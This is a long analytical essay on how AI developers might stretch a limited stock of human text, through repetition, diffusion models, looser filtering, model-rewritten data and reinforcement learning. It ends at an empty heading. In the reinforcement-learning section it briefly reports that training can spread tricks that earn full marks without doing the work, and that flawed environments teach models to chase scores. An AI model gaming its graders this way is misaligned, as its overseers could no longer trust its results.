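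In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25 million to 100 million distinct tokens. They fitted the 2023 formula to the results and got an R\* of about 494 for diffusion models and 31 for ordinary ones. With 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model reached a loss of 3.55 after 500 passes, while the best ordinary model reached 3.71 after 50.

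Diffusion models learn much less than ordinary models from the first pass over a text, so an R\* of 494 does not make text almost 500 times as useful. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute to match ordinary models on fresh text. A more useful figure is the multiplier of 3 from a direct comparison in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters trained on 0.5 billion distinct tokens performed about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion.

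Gao and colleagues replied that most of this advantage comes from hiding tokens, which developers can also do with an ordinary model. In their 120-pass experiment, ordinary training gave an average benchmark score of 46.8%. Hiding random input tokens raised it to 48.0%, almost the same as the full diffusion method at 48.1%. Stronger weight decay gave 50.0%, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, gave 51.3% when applied to the feed-forward layers.

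The earlier papers had partly addressed this reply. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise helped ordinary models but did not close the gap, and Prabhudesai and colleagues got no benefit from hiding tokens or from dropout in the attention layers. But Prabhudesai and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.1, which later work found far too low for repeated text, and Gao and colleagues also saw little benefit from this kind of dropout. It is therefore unproven that diffusion models do better than a well-regularised ordinary model.

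Diffusion would also need far more compute to overtake ordinary training when the stock of text is large. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the compute required grows a little faster than the square of the number of distinct tokens. For 100 trillion tokens, their fit gives about 5 × 10^32 FLOP, nearly 20,000 times the compute at the cap. This figure extrapolates their fit to a million times more text than they tested, but it suggests that diffusion will help first in fields with little data.

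### Filtered text repeated, or more text of lower quality

Developers run short of text partly because they discard most of the web. RefinedWeb's filters keep 13% of the raw text, and the stricter DCLM-Baseline keeps about 2%. A developer who has used up the filtered text can repeat it or loosen the filter.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared these options by training models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl. Small models did better on filtered text. With a sample of 670 million tokens, models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions, however often those were repeated. Large models even learned something from pages with their words shuffled, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

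The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform RefinedWeb rises steeply with the size of the sample. The team projects that the full 240 trillion tokens would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10^30 FLOP, about 36 times the compute at the cap. At the current growth rate, compute would reach that level a little over two years after it reaches the cap. The discarded pages would only break even at that point, so loosening the filter adds nothing to the usable stock before then.

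Results that favour heavy filtering fit this pattern, since they come from runs with far less compute. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German-language models trained repeatedly on strictly filtered text beat models trained on a random sample of fresh text, even when the filtered text was repeated well over four times. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) trained models of up to 20 billion parameters with four passes over 570 billion high-quality tokens, because this had worked better than one pass over a larger, poorer corpus. *Introspective X Training* (2026), by contrast, found that training only on the highest-quality text began to hurt performance at about 10^21 FLOP.

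### Combining the multipliers

| Method | Multiplier | Compared with | Model size | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes | 3.4 to 3.7 | One pass | 8.7 billion | 44 billion |
| 16 passes with strong weight decay | 7.4 | One pass | 250 million | 200 million |
| Much stronger weight decay | 2.1 | Best ordinary repetition | 1.4 billion | 200 million |
| The same, with an ensemble | 3.75 | Best ordinary repetition | Five of 1.4 billion | 200 million |
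| Ensemble for further mathematics training | 17.5 | Fresh text, original settings | Eight of 3 billion | 4 billion |
| Diffusion | About 3 | Ordinary repetition | 1 billion | 0.5 billion |

A forecaster can't multiply these figures together. Weight decay, dropout and diffusion all reduce memorisation, so using one leaves less to gain from the others. Epoch AI's 300 trillion tokens already include the gain from four passes. The 3.75 for regularised ensembles is a gain on top of repetition, because the baseline had already used the best number of passes. If that gain held at the frontier and developers could afford it, it would postpone the limit by about 1.6 years. But the stock contains at least 60 trillion distinct tokens, 300,000 times as many as the experiment used.

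### The comparison with human learning

Human learning is often cited as proof that much larger gains are possible. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 150 million words, or 200 million tokens. The language model Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 180,000 times as many. Yu and Xiong cite 2023 research on this gap as a sign that models may not be making full use of the text they have.

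The comparison shows that a learning system can acquire language and general reasoning from very little text, but it is weaker evidence about what a language model could learn from the same words. Children also see, touch and experiment, and other people answer their questions and correct their mistakes. Vision alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since people born blind learn language too. Evolution also shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much training data that inheritance is worth. People and language models also end up with different knowledge. A frontier model can answer questions on law, medicine and thousands of other subjects in dozens of languages, which is more than anyone could learn from 150 million words.

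The human example also gives forecasters no basis for estimating when machines will catch up. The main experiments by Kim and colleagues happened to use about as much text as a person takes in over 20 years. They estimated that, even with unlimited compute, their best method would reach a loss of 3.17 on that text, far above the floor of about 1.9 implied by their fits. On a logarithmic scale, their estimated multiplier of 5.2 covers about a seventh of the gap between Qwen3 and a person. Closing the rest would probably take a different way of learning.

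## Whether text written by models can replace human text

Repetition and better training can make a fixed stock of text go several times further, but to enlarge the stock, developers would have to use text written by models. The best-known objection to this is model collapse. Research on collapse mostly follows models that learn from one another's output over many generations, whereas developers who make synthetic text for pretraining usually have a model rewrite human documents once.

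### How model collapse happens

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Nicolas Papernot, a co-author, compared it to photocopying a photocopy. In early collapse, models lose the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

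Three kinds of error add up over the generations. A finite sample misses some rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the true pattern however much data it is trained on, and the training procedure may not find the best fit. Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse.

Suppose a fact appears in one of every million documents, and each model writes a million documents for the next one to learn from. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the fact has a 37% chance of being missing from the first batch. Once a batch leaves it out, no later model can recover it. The table shows the chance that a fact has disappeared, by how common it was at the start.

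| Appearances per million documents | Lost after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | less than one in a million |

The realistic danger is the loss of rare material. Common facts are safe for a long time, and complete collapse is remote. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that, in this kind of model, the expected number of generations before every document is identical grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. A dataset of a million documents would take millions of generations to reach that point. With as much text as the web holds, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

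Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using a set of Wikipedia articles. Further training on the articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The team then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block, and trained the next generation on these continuations alone.

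Later generations did worse, although the decline levelled off. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity in an earlier version of the experiment settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. The writing deteriorated visibly, and the ninth generation responded to a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10% of the original articles at every generation, performance fell only slightly.

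The design probably sped up the loss of rare text. The team discarded the original articles and generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling from all possible ones.

### Keeping the human text

Developers keep their human text when they acquire synthetic text, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested both replacing the data at each generation and adding to it. The team pretrained series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, the loss rose at every model size, and faster when sampling favored likely words more strongly. When the team added the output to the existing data, the loss stayed level or fell.

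The added data also made the later training sets larger, which might have explained the difference. In a control experiment, the team let the datasets grow at the same rate but filled them entirely with the latest model's output. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

A simple statistical model shows why. In linear regression, each generation adds new random error. If new data replace the old, these errors add up in full, so the expected squared error after n generations is n times that of the first. If new data are added to the old, generation i supplies only 1/i of the total, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i² of what it would otherwise be. The sum of 1/i² never exceeds π²/6, so the expected squared error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first generation.

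| Generation | Error if data are replaced | If all data are synthetic but the dataset grows | If data are added to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

This is a good answer to the fear that AI-written web pages will ruin future models, but a weaker argument for making synthetic text on purpose, because an error of 1.64 is still worse than an error of 1. The reassurance about web pages is also limited, since image models in the same paper slowly got worse when trained on accumulated data and stopped producing details such as glasses. The "real" stories in the language experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they may have had fewer rare elements to lose than human writing does.

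Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, gave a more pessimistic result. They studied regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data while the total grew without limit. More data reduces the ordinary errors towards zero, but an extra term remains, which in the limit is approximately

p² × m

where p is the synthetic share of the data and m measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. If p stays fixed, the error cannot fall below this floor, however much data the developer adds. The paper stresses that a synthetic share of 1% is enough to create a floor. But since p enters as a square, the floor at 1% is only a ten-thousandth as high as with purely synthetic data. At 30% it is 9% as high.

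The theory also counts data as synthetic if they differ from the test data. By that definition, ordinary web pages are partly synthetic, because people judge language models mainly on conversations and questions. *BeyondWeb*, a paper from a data company, used a model to classify 10,000 web documents and found that less than 2.7% were conversational. Rewriting a page as questions and answers may therefore bring the training data closer to the test data, which would be an improvement under the theory.

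Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2024 reply, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. In one experiment with images of faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the increase had stopped. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error under realistic conditions, but they expect models to lose some rare material. They leave open whether synthetic data will change the scaling laws.

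Later theory has made the conditions more exact. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that adding data prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the human share approaches zero, but it constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies a network of models that train on one another's output. A model collapses if its data come, directly or through other models, from models with no stable source. A model trained only on synthetic text can avoid collapse if the model that wrote the text learned from stable sources.

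A model can get worse at some skills without its average score falling. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examined individual skills in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on accumulated synthetic answers to school mathematics problems. The synthetic data could strengthen skills the model already had, but some weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling, got weaker. This matters more to forecasters than complete collapse, because further progress depends largely on models improving at what they cannot yet do well.

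The remedies are also easier to apply to text a developer has generated than to text from the web. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), they rely on the developer controlling the training loop, knowing which model wrote the text, or having labels that mark good examples. None of these conditions holds for an unlabelled page from a crawl. Older crawls contain little model-written text, so Shumailov and colleagues expect developers who started early to have an advantage.

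### Rewritten web pages in pretraining

Rewriting avoids the worst case in the collapse experiments, because each new text starts from a human document rather than the previous model's output. The largest controlled study is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, for which Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared web pages, rewritten web pages and newly generated textbook chapters, alone and in mixtures.

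Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, but mixtures of the two did much better. With one third rewritten text and two thirds web text, a model reached the same loss with five to ten times less data at the larger budgets. In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites was about 30% for every size tested. For question-and-answer rewrites, the best share fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones.

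Models trained only on textbook-style text had clearly higher losses than models trained on web text, and in small runs the best share of textbook-style text was often below 5%. A mixture with one third textbook-style text reached a lower loss than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but this advantage seemed to shrink as models grew. Kang and colleagues conclude that textbook-style text shows some of the patterns predicted by research on model collapse, while rewritten text does not. The source document may supply rare details that a model writing from memory leaves out, which would explain the difference.

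The five- to tenfold gain needs two corrections before it is used in a forecast. The study's web text was unfiltered, and one of its prompts was for clear, well-structured prose, so part of the gain came from cleaning up poor pages. A developer with good filters has less to gain. The figure also excludes the compute spent on rewriting. When a 7-billion-parameter model rewrites text for a 1-billion-parameter model, rewriting each token takes nearly five times as much compute as training on it. If a third of the tokens are rewritten, a five- to tenfold gain in data becomes roughly a two- to fourfold gain in compute.

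*BeyondWeb* reports gains of a similar size. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on its data needed 23 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly curated web dataset. That is a 7.7-fold speed-up, but the speed-up over an existing set of good synthetic text was 2.7-fold. DatologyAI, which produced the paper, sells data curation, so it had an interest in a favourable result, and it did not publish the full recipe.

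Its smaller experiments are more useful because they separate the possible causes. Each trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens and measured its average accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of good web text, used twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion different tokens | 46.2% |
| 10 billion tokens and a model's continuations of them | 46.2% |
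| 10 billion tokens and plain summaries of them | 46.7% |
| 10 billion tokens and rewrites of poorer pages | 48.6% |
| 10 billion tokens and rewrites of the same text | 49.2% |
| The company's full method | 50.4% |

Even plain summaries helped, apparently because they put more information into each token. Rewriting good pages that were already in the training set helped more than rewriting poorer pages with new content. DatologyAI presents the experiment as proof that synthetic data can get past the data wall. But using the text twice lowered performance by only 0.7 percentage points, so the shortage of text was hardly a constraint. The company also acknowledges that the model writing the continuations was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added knowledge from that training.

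Both studies suggest that the rewriting model does not have to be large. DatologyAI saw little improvement beyond 3 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model produced better rewrites than a 3-billion-parameter one, but that a 70-billion-parameter model gave no further gain and sometimes did worse.

### How much text to rewrite, and at what cost

Neither study charged the rewriting to the training budget. Roberts and colleagues do so in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They extend the Chinchilla law with the share of training tokens that are rewritten, R, and the amount of human text available, T:

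L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms are the usual ones for model size and data. F is a penalty for repeating human text, and it is zero until the mixture needs more human text than exists. The new part is E(R), which replaces the constant floor of the Chinchilla law:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ × log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ × log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

All the symbols except R are fitted constants. The term with λₙ rises as human text is removed from the mixture, because rewriting does not preserve some of its patterns. The term with λₛ falls as rewrites add patterns that are scarce in the human text. The best share balances the two effects, after allowing for cost.

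Total compute is

C = 6ND + 4 × N_r × R × D

where N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriting model. The second term is the cost of rewriting, assuming that each new version is as long as its source. For a model with 200 million parameters, a rewriter with 1.7 billion makes each rewritten token almost seven times as expensive as a human one. For a model with 22 billion parameters, the same rewriter adds only about 5%.

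The team first tested a situation with plenty of human text. The human text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the rewrites came from FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token dataset created for *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*. SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, had turned the pages into tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. By the formula, generating all of FinePhrase took about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

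For general text, the estimated best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22 FLOP, mainly because rewriting takes less compute relative to training as the trained model grows. Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to much smaller runs and then trained four models at 10^22 FLOP, with 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewritten text. The model with 32% had the lowest loss, which was within 1.1% of the prediction.

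The best share of model-written text depends heavily on the subject. Under the fitted law, its upper limit is 32% for general text, 77% for question answering, and 100% for mathematics and code. The paper attributes the last figure to SmolLM2's training on better mathematics and code than FineWeb-Edu contains. Some of what the model learned carried over into its rewrites. A frontier developer would need another source for that knowledge, since no stronger model exists to write the text.

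The team found that the 32% model predicted text better than its rewriter did on 10 of 16 sources, though it was trained with about a tenth of the compute. The table shows results for some of these sources in bits per byte, a form of the loss that does not depend on the tokenizer. Lower values are better.

| Source | Human text only | 32% rewritten | The rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (WikiText-103) | 0.682 | 0.673 | 0.711 |
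| Web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Web pages (mC4) | 0.841 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| Tweets | 2.591 | 2.453 | 2.455 |
| Reddit | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.001 |
| Computer code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

A model can therefore surpass the one that wrote part of its training data, which contradicts the simplest version of the photocopy argument. But rewriting explains only some of the success. The model trained on human text alone beat the rewriter on six sources. Adding rewritten text brought wins on four more, each by less than 0.01 bits per byte. The new model also had about 13 times as many parameters as the rewriter, and its compute budget did not include the 10^23 FLOP used to train the rewriter.

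The improvement over human text alone averaged about 7% and was just as uneven. A third of that average came from the only source made up of computer code, which FineWeb-Edu has little of. The improvement was little more than 1% on Wikipedia, and there was none on C4. Rewriting seems to have helped mostly where the human text was a poor match for the test. In line with this, Roberts and colleagues found smaller gains when they started from DCLM, another filtered web dataset.

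### Rewriting when human text is scarce

A second set of experiments more closely matches the situation of a frontier developer, which has limited text and no stronger model to copy. Roberts and colleagues set aside 5 billion tokens of human text and trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they first trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over those tokens. The only outside help was 7 million tokens of sample rewrites by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, used to teach the rewriters to follow instructions.

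At every model size, the best mixture of human text and rewrites reached a lower loss than any amount of repetition of the human text alone. The advantage grew with compute, and so did the share of rewrites in the best mixture. For the 3-billion-parameter model, that share rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes over the human text to 71% with enough for 24. With the larger amount, generating the rewrites took about a third of the compute. The model trained on the human text nearly five times, and on about 12 tokens of rewrites for every token of the original.

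Rewriting the human text worked better than repeating it from the start on mathematics and code, but on question answering, repeating worked better until the budget reached about six passes. These results are the best evidence so far that models can make useful pretraining text without a stronger teacher, although the sample rewrites may have passed on a little of GLM-5.2's knowledge.

Yu and Xiong get more from each document by training the rewriter as well. Their method, SynPro, starts from a 1-billion-parameter model and uses reinforcement learning to reward good writing, faithfulness to the source, and usefulness to the model in training. They estimate usefulness from how strongly each text relates to a separate reference set. Whenever progress stalls, they update the rewriter to focus on material the model has not yet learned and have it rewrite the human text again.

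SynPro's results depended heavily on how faithful the rewritten text was. Without special training, the rewriter produced faithful questions and answers only 35% of the time, and more than half of its output contained wrong or unsupported answers. The full method raised the faithful share to 96%. In the main test with a 400-million-parameter model, SynPro closed 79% of the gap between repeating the available text and having as much new text as the model could use, but only 39% without the reward for faithfulness.

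The next table compares SynPro with training on the same total number of tokens of entirely new human text. The multiplier is the number of effective tokens relative to plain repetition. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Model size | Human text available | Multiplier | Average score, SynPro | Average, new text | HellaSwag, SynPro | HellaSwag, new text |
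|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 0.4 billion tokens | 3.4 | 47.8% | 48.4% | 34.9% | 37.3% |
| 0.4 billion | 0.8 billion | 5.2 | 50.3% | 51.2% | 38.7% | 43.0% |
| 0.4 billion | 1.2 billion | 8.6 | 51.8% | 51.3% | 41.7% | 43.3% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 3.7 | 55.8% | 55.6% | 49.2% | 52.6% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 3.4 | 58.6% | 57.8% | 53.9% | 56.5% |

SynPro matched or beat new text on average in three of the five settings, but lost on HellaSwag in all five. Its largest gains were on tests of common-sense and factual questions, and much of its output is questions with answers, so part of its success probably comes from practice with the format. New human text was still better for learning how ordinary passages continue, which pretraining measures directly.

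For a fixed model size, the multiplier grew with the amount of human text. But when human text stayed at a tenth of the compute-optimal amount, the multiplier fell from 5.2 to 3.7 and then 3.4 as the models grew. Three points are too few to tell whether the decline would continue or level off in larger models.

Other methods clearly level off. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on up to 700 million synthetic tokens about a fixed set of documents. Performance plateaued with every existing method, even when a stronger model wrote the text. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which synthetic mathematics text stopped helping at around 300 billion tokens, and a projection that paraphrasing stops helping models with more than 7 billion parameters. Their own 22-billion-parameter model did benefit, but it had plenty of human text and a rewriter trained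 on 11 trillion tokens. It is therefore still unclear whether a large model can gain from rewrites of a corpus it has already used up.

### Where new information can come from

A theorem of information theory seems to rule out any gain from training on text written by models. Processing can lose information but not create it, so if a model knows the world only through its training text, its output cannot contain more information about the world than that text did. For example, a rewriter trained on 5 billion tokens cannot supply a fact that was missing from that text.

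But the theorem applies to the information in the text, not to how much of it a model learns. A page may state a fact once, in a form from which a model learns little. Rewriting it as a question, a summary and a worked example gives the model more chances to connect the fact to other things it knows. Yu and Xiong conclude that human text is underused rather than exhausted. Their finding that rewrites close to the source helped most supports this explanation. So does the small benefit of larger rewriters, which know more but do not write much better training text.

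A second source of improvement is knowledge that the rewriting model learned elsewhere, which explains much of the gain in mathematics and code in the SmolLM2 experiments. This knowledge cannot add to what the best model knows.

Outside checks add information. When only one of a model's 100 attempts at a problem is right, a test that identifies it adds up to log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of information that the model did not have. *SynthSentry* cites work in which selecting synthetic data with a reliable check restored the scaling that was lost with unchecked synthetic data. People add the same kind of information when they choose which AI-written drafts to publish.

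Tools such as a search engine or a laboratory instrument can supply facts that no training document contained. Added compute, used for example to multiply large numbers or search for a proof, only works out consequences of what is already given, but those can be just as new to the model. There is no obvious limit to how much useful text can be produced by computation, but it covers only subjects where a computer can derive or check the answer.

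Rewriting can also lose information. In the experiments for *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewriting shortened documents from an average of 1,243 tokens to 708, partly because of a length limit. A shorter version may be clearer, but it probably omits some details, and the rarest are the hardest to replace. This is a practical reason to keep the originals in the training mixture.

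### From small experiments to frontier models

The largest run in these studies used 10^22 FLOP, about 1/50,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. The experiment without a stronger rewriter used 5 billion tokens of human text, 1/60,000 of the assumed stock of 300 trillion. A frontier model may already have learned from the original text most of what it could learn from a small rewriter's versions. No public study has tested these methods on a model that large, so it is unknown whether it would learn more from a stronger rewriter's versions.

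Compute is unlikely to limit rewriting if small models remain good enough at it. Rewriting all 300 trillion tokens once with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 10^25 FLOP, or 0.03% of the compute at which text runs out in the worked example. Rewriting would take a substantial share of compute only if the rewriter had to be nearly as large as the model being trained.

How long rewrites can postpone the data wall also depends on how much of a large model's training set they can fill. At current growth in compute, human text would last about six months longer if rewrites of equal quality filled 32% of the training set, and about 18 months longer if they filled 71%. These extensions would be shorter if the rewrites were less useful than new human text, and longer if they were more useful, as they seemed to be when the human text was unfiltered.

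These experiments also cover only one round of rewriting, or a few rounds that each start from the same human documents. But earlier models wrote many of the web pages that a laboratory rewrites in 2026, and the model doing the rewriting has probably trained on synthetic text too. If models gradually lose rare knowledge over several generations, the decline might not show up in average loss or benchmark scores.

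Laboratories have nevertheless adopted rewriting. According to *BeyondWeb*, the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have reported substantial use of rewriting or meaningful gains from it. Microsoft used it for Phi-4, and NVIDIA published 1.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text made from the best web pages in its collection. In 2025 Kang and colleagues still thought developers used synthetic data less for their largest models, but by October 2026 Roberts and colleagues called rewrites a standard part of pretraining.

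Such wide adoption suggests that rewriting is worth its cost, since laboratories can run private comparisons before they commit a large budget. But it provides little evidence of how far rewriting can extend the supply of human text. *BeyondWeb* does not report what share of the training data for GPT-5 or Grok was synthetic, and a developer may rewrite pages to improve their quality or format long before it runs out of new ones.

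## Whether reinforcement learning removes the need for more text

Unlike rewriting, which starts from a document that a person wrote, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks starts from a task, and the model produces the training text by trying to solve it. A developer with enough tasks and compute could therefore keep training after human text runs out. But someone has to supply the tasks and the graders, and these may also become scarce.

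### How attempts become training data

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer who wants a model to make better slides. A data company builds a copy of PowerPoint for the model to work in, and hires consultants and designers to write a rubric for grading the results. The model makes many slide decks, most of them poor at first, and each one gets a grade. Training then makes the choices behind the better decks more likely. For coding tasks, data companies buy the records of real software projects, which include bugs and their fixes. The model starts with the code from before a fix, and tests check whether its own fix works.

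In a widely used version of the method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training software subtracts the average grade from each attempt's grade. Training then makes every token in an attempt slightly more likely if the result is positive, or slightly less likely if it is negative. When all the attempts get the same grade, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

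A task is therefore useful only while the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The table shows how often a group of 64 attempts contains both outcomes. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives 64 as the group size for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that a group of 64 contains both outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
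| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 6% |

A model learns almost nothing from tasks that are far too hard for it, and tasks become less useful for training as it masters them. To keep improving the model, developers need a steady supply of harder tasks.

Reinforcement learning produces a great deal of text. Mechanize assumes an average of 500,000 tokens per attempt. At that length, 64 attempts at each of 100,000 tasks come to 3.2 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the training set that Alibaba used for Qwen3. But each attempt receives only one pass-or-fail grade, and the 6.4 million grades contain at most 6.4 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. Pretraining, by contrast, corrects the model at every token. Reinforcement learning is therefore good at teaching a model to choose well among things it can already do, but it teaches facts very slowly.

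### Why mathematics and code suit the method

Programs can check mathematics and code quickly, cheaply and with few mistakes, so a model can make millions of attempts without a person checking them. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, notes that when OpenAI trained GPT-4o with reinforcement learning to make o1, the largest gains came in subjects where programs can check answers this way.

There is no such test for a good slide deck or a sound business plan. A rubric can cover whether the text is legible and the figures add up, but that is only part of what a client would want, and a model has to apply the rubric because people are too slow. Training also rewards whatever the grader accepts, including work it accepts by mistake. If one attempt in ten thousand gets full marks without doing the work, training will make that trick more common. Kaplan has warned that flawed reward environments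 can teach models to chase scores, according to IT之家.

Even in coding, graders are often wrong. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of software repairs, and found substantial problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it checked, according to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry. A training task with the same faults would punish correct repairs or reward wrong ones. Mathematics and code have better checks than other fields, but people still have to build them carefully.

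### Higher scores at nearly the same loss

Kaplan compared models' pretraining losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and o3 far outscored GPT-4o at almost the same loss. This is still the clearest evidence that models can improve without better pretraining. Epoch AI publishes its own scores for all seven models in the comparison, so the result can be checked against outside data.

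| Model | Release | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 130.0 | fixed by definition |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 133 | 134.1 | 129.0 to 139.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 140 | 141.6 | 138.1 to 143.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 127 | 128.3 | 117.9 to 130.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.5 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
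| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137 | 137.2 | 131.4 to 139.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 149 | 146.8 | 143.9 to 148.9 |

The two sets of scores agree closely, and the interval for GPT-4.5 lies below those for o1 and o3, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance. Kaplan, quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A developer with a good pretrained model can count on some level of ability, and later training may add a lot to it.

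o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o and scored 22 points higher. By a rough calculation, pretraining would have needed almost three years to produce that gain without the later training. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, a 22-point gain would have required a loss about 0.06 lower, and OpenAI's loss was falling by about 0.022 a year before 2026, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). However, the assumed relationship between loss and score comes from a single pair of models, and a point on the index may not mean the same at every level.

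Part of the gain also comes from the extra compute spent on each answer. o1 and o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Epoch AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of such reasoning. The effect of this compute is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning taught the models to use the extra reasoning well.

### The acceleration from 2024

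If reinforcement learning opened a new source of progress, capability should have grown faster once developers began to use it heavily. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and it dates the change to April 2024. It also cites a 40% acceleration from October 2024 in the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

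April 2024 is five months before OpenAI previewed o1, so the dates match only roughly. The estimate of a turning point depends on a few leading models, and developers may have used reinforcement learning on code before they released models that reason at length.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the link more directly. It repeatedly fits eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of capability and checks how well each curve predicts later results. On three of the measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks), two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study does not establish an exact growth rate.

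The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests whether models can solve unusual machine-learning problems in only five submissions and without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning has the best graders. This pattern supports the view that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but it is also a reason not to assume that other abilities improved as quickly.

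### What tasks and experts cost

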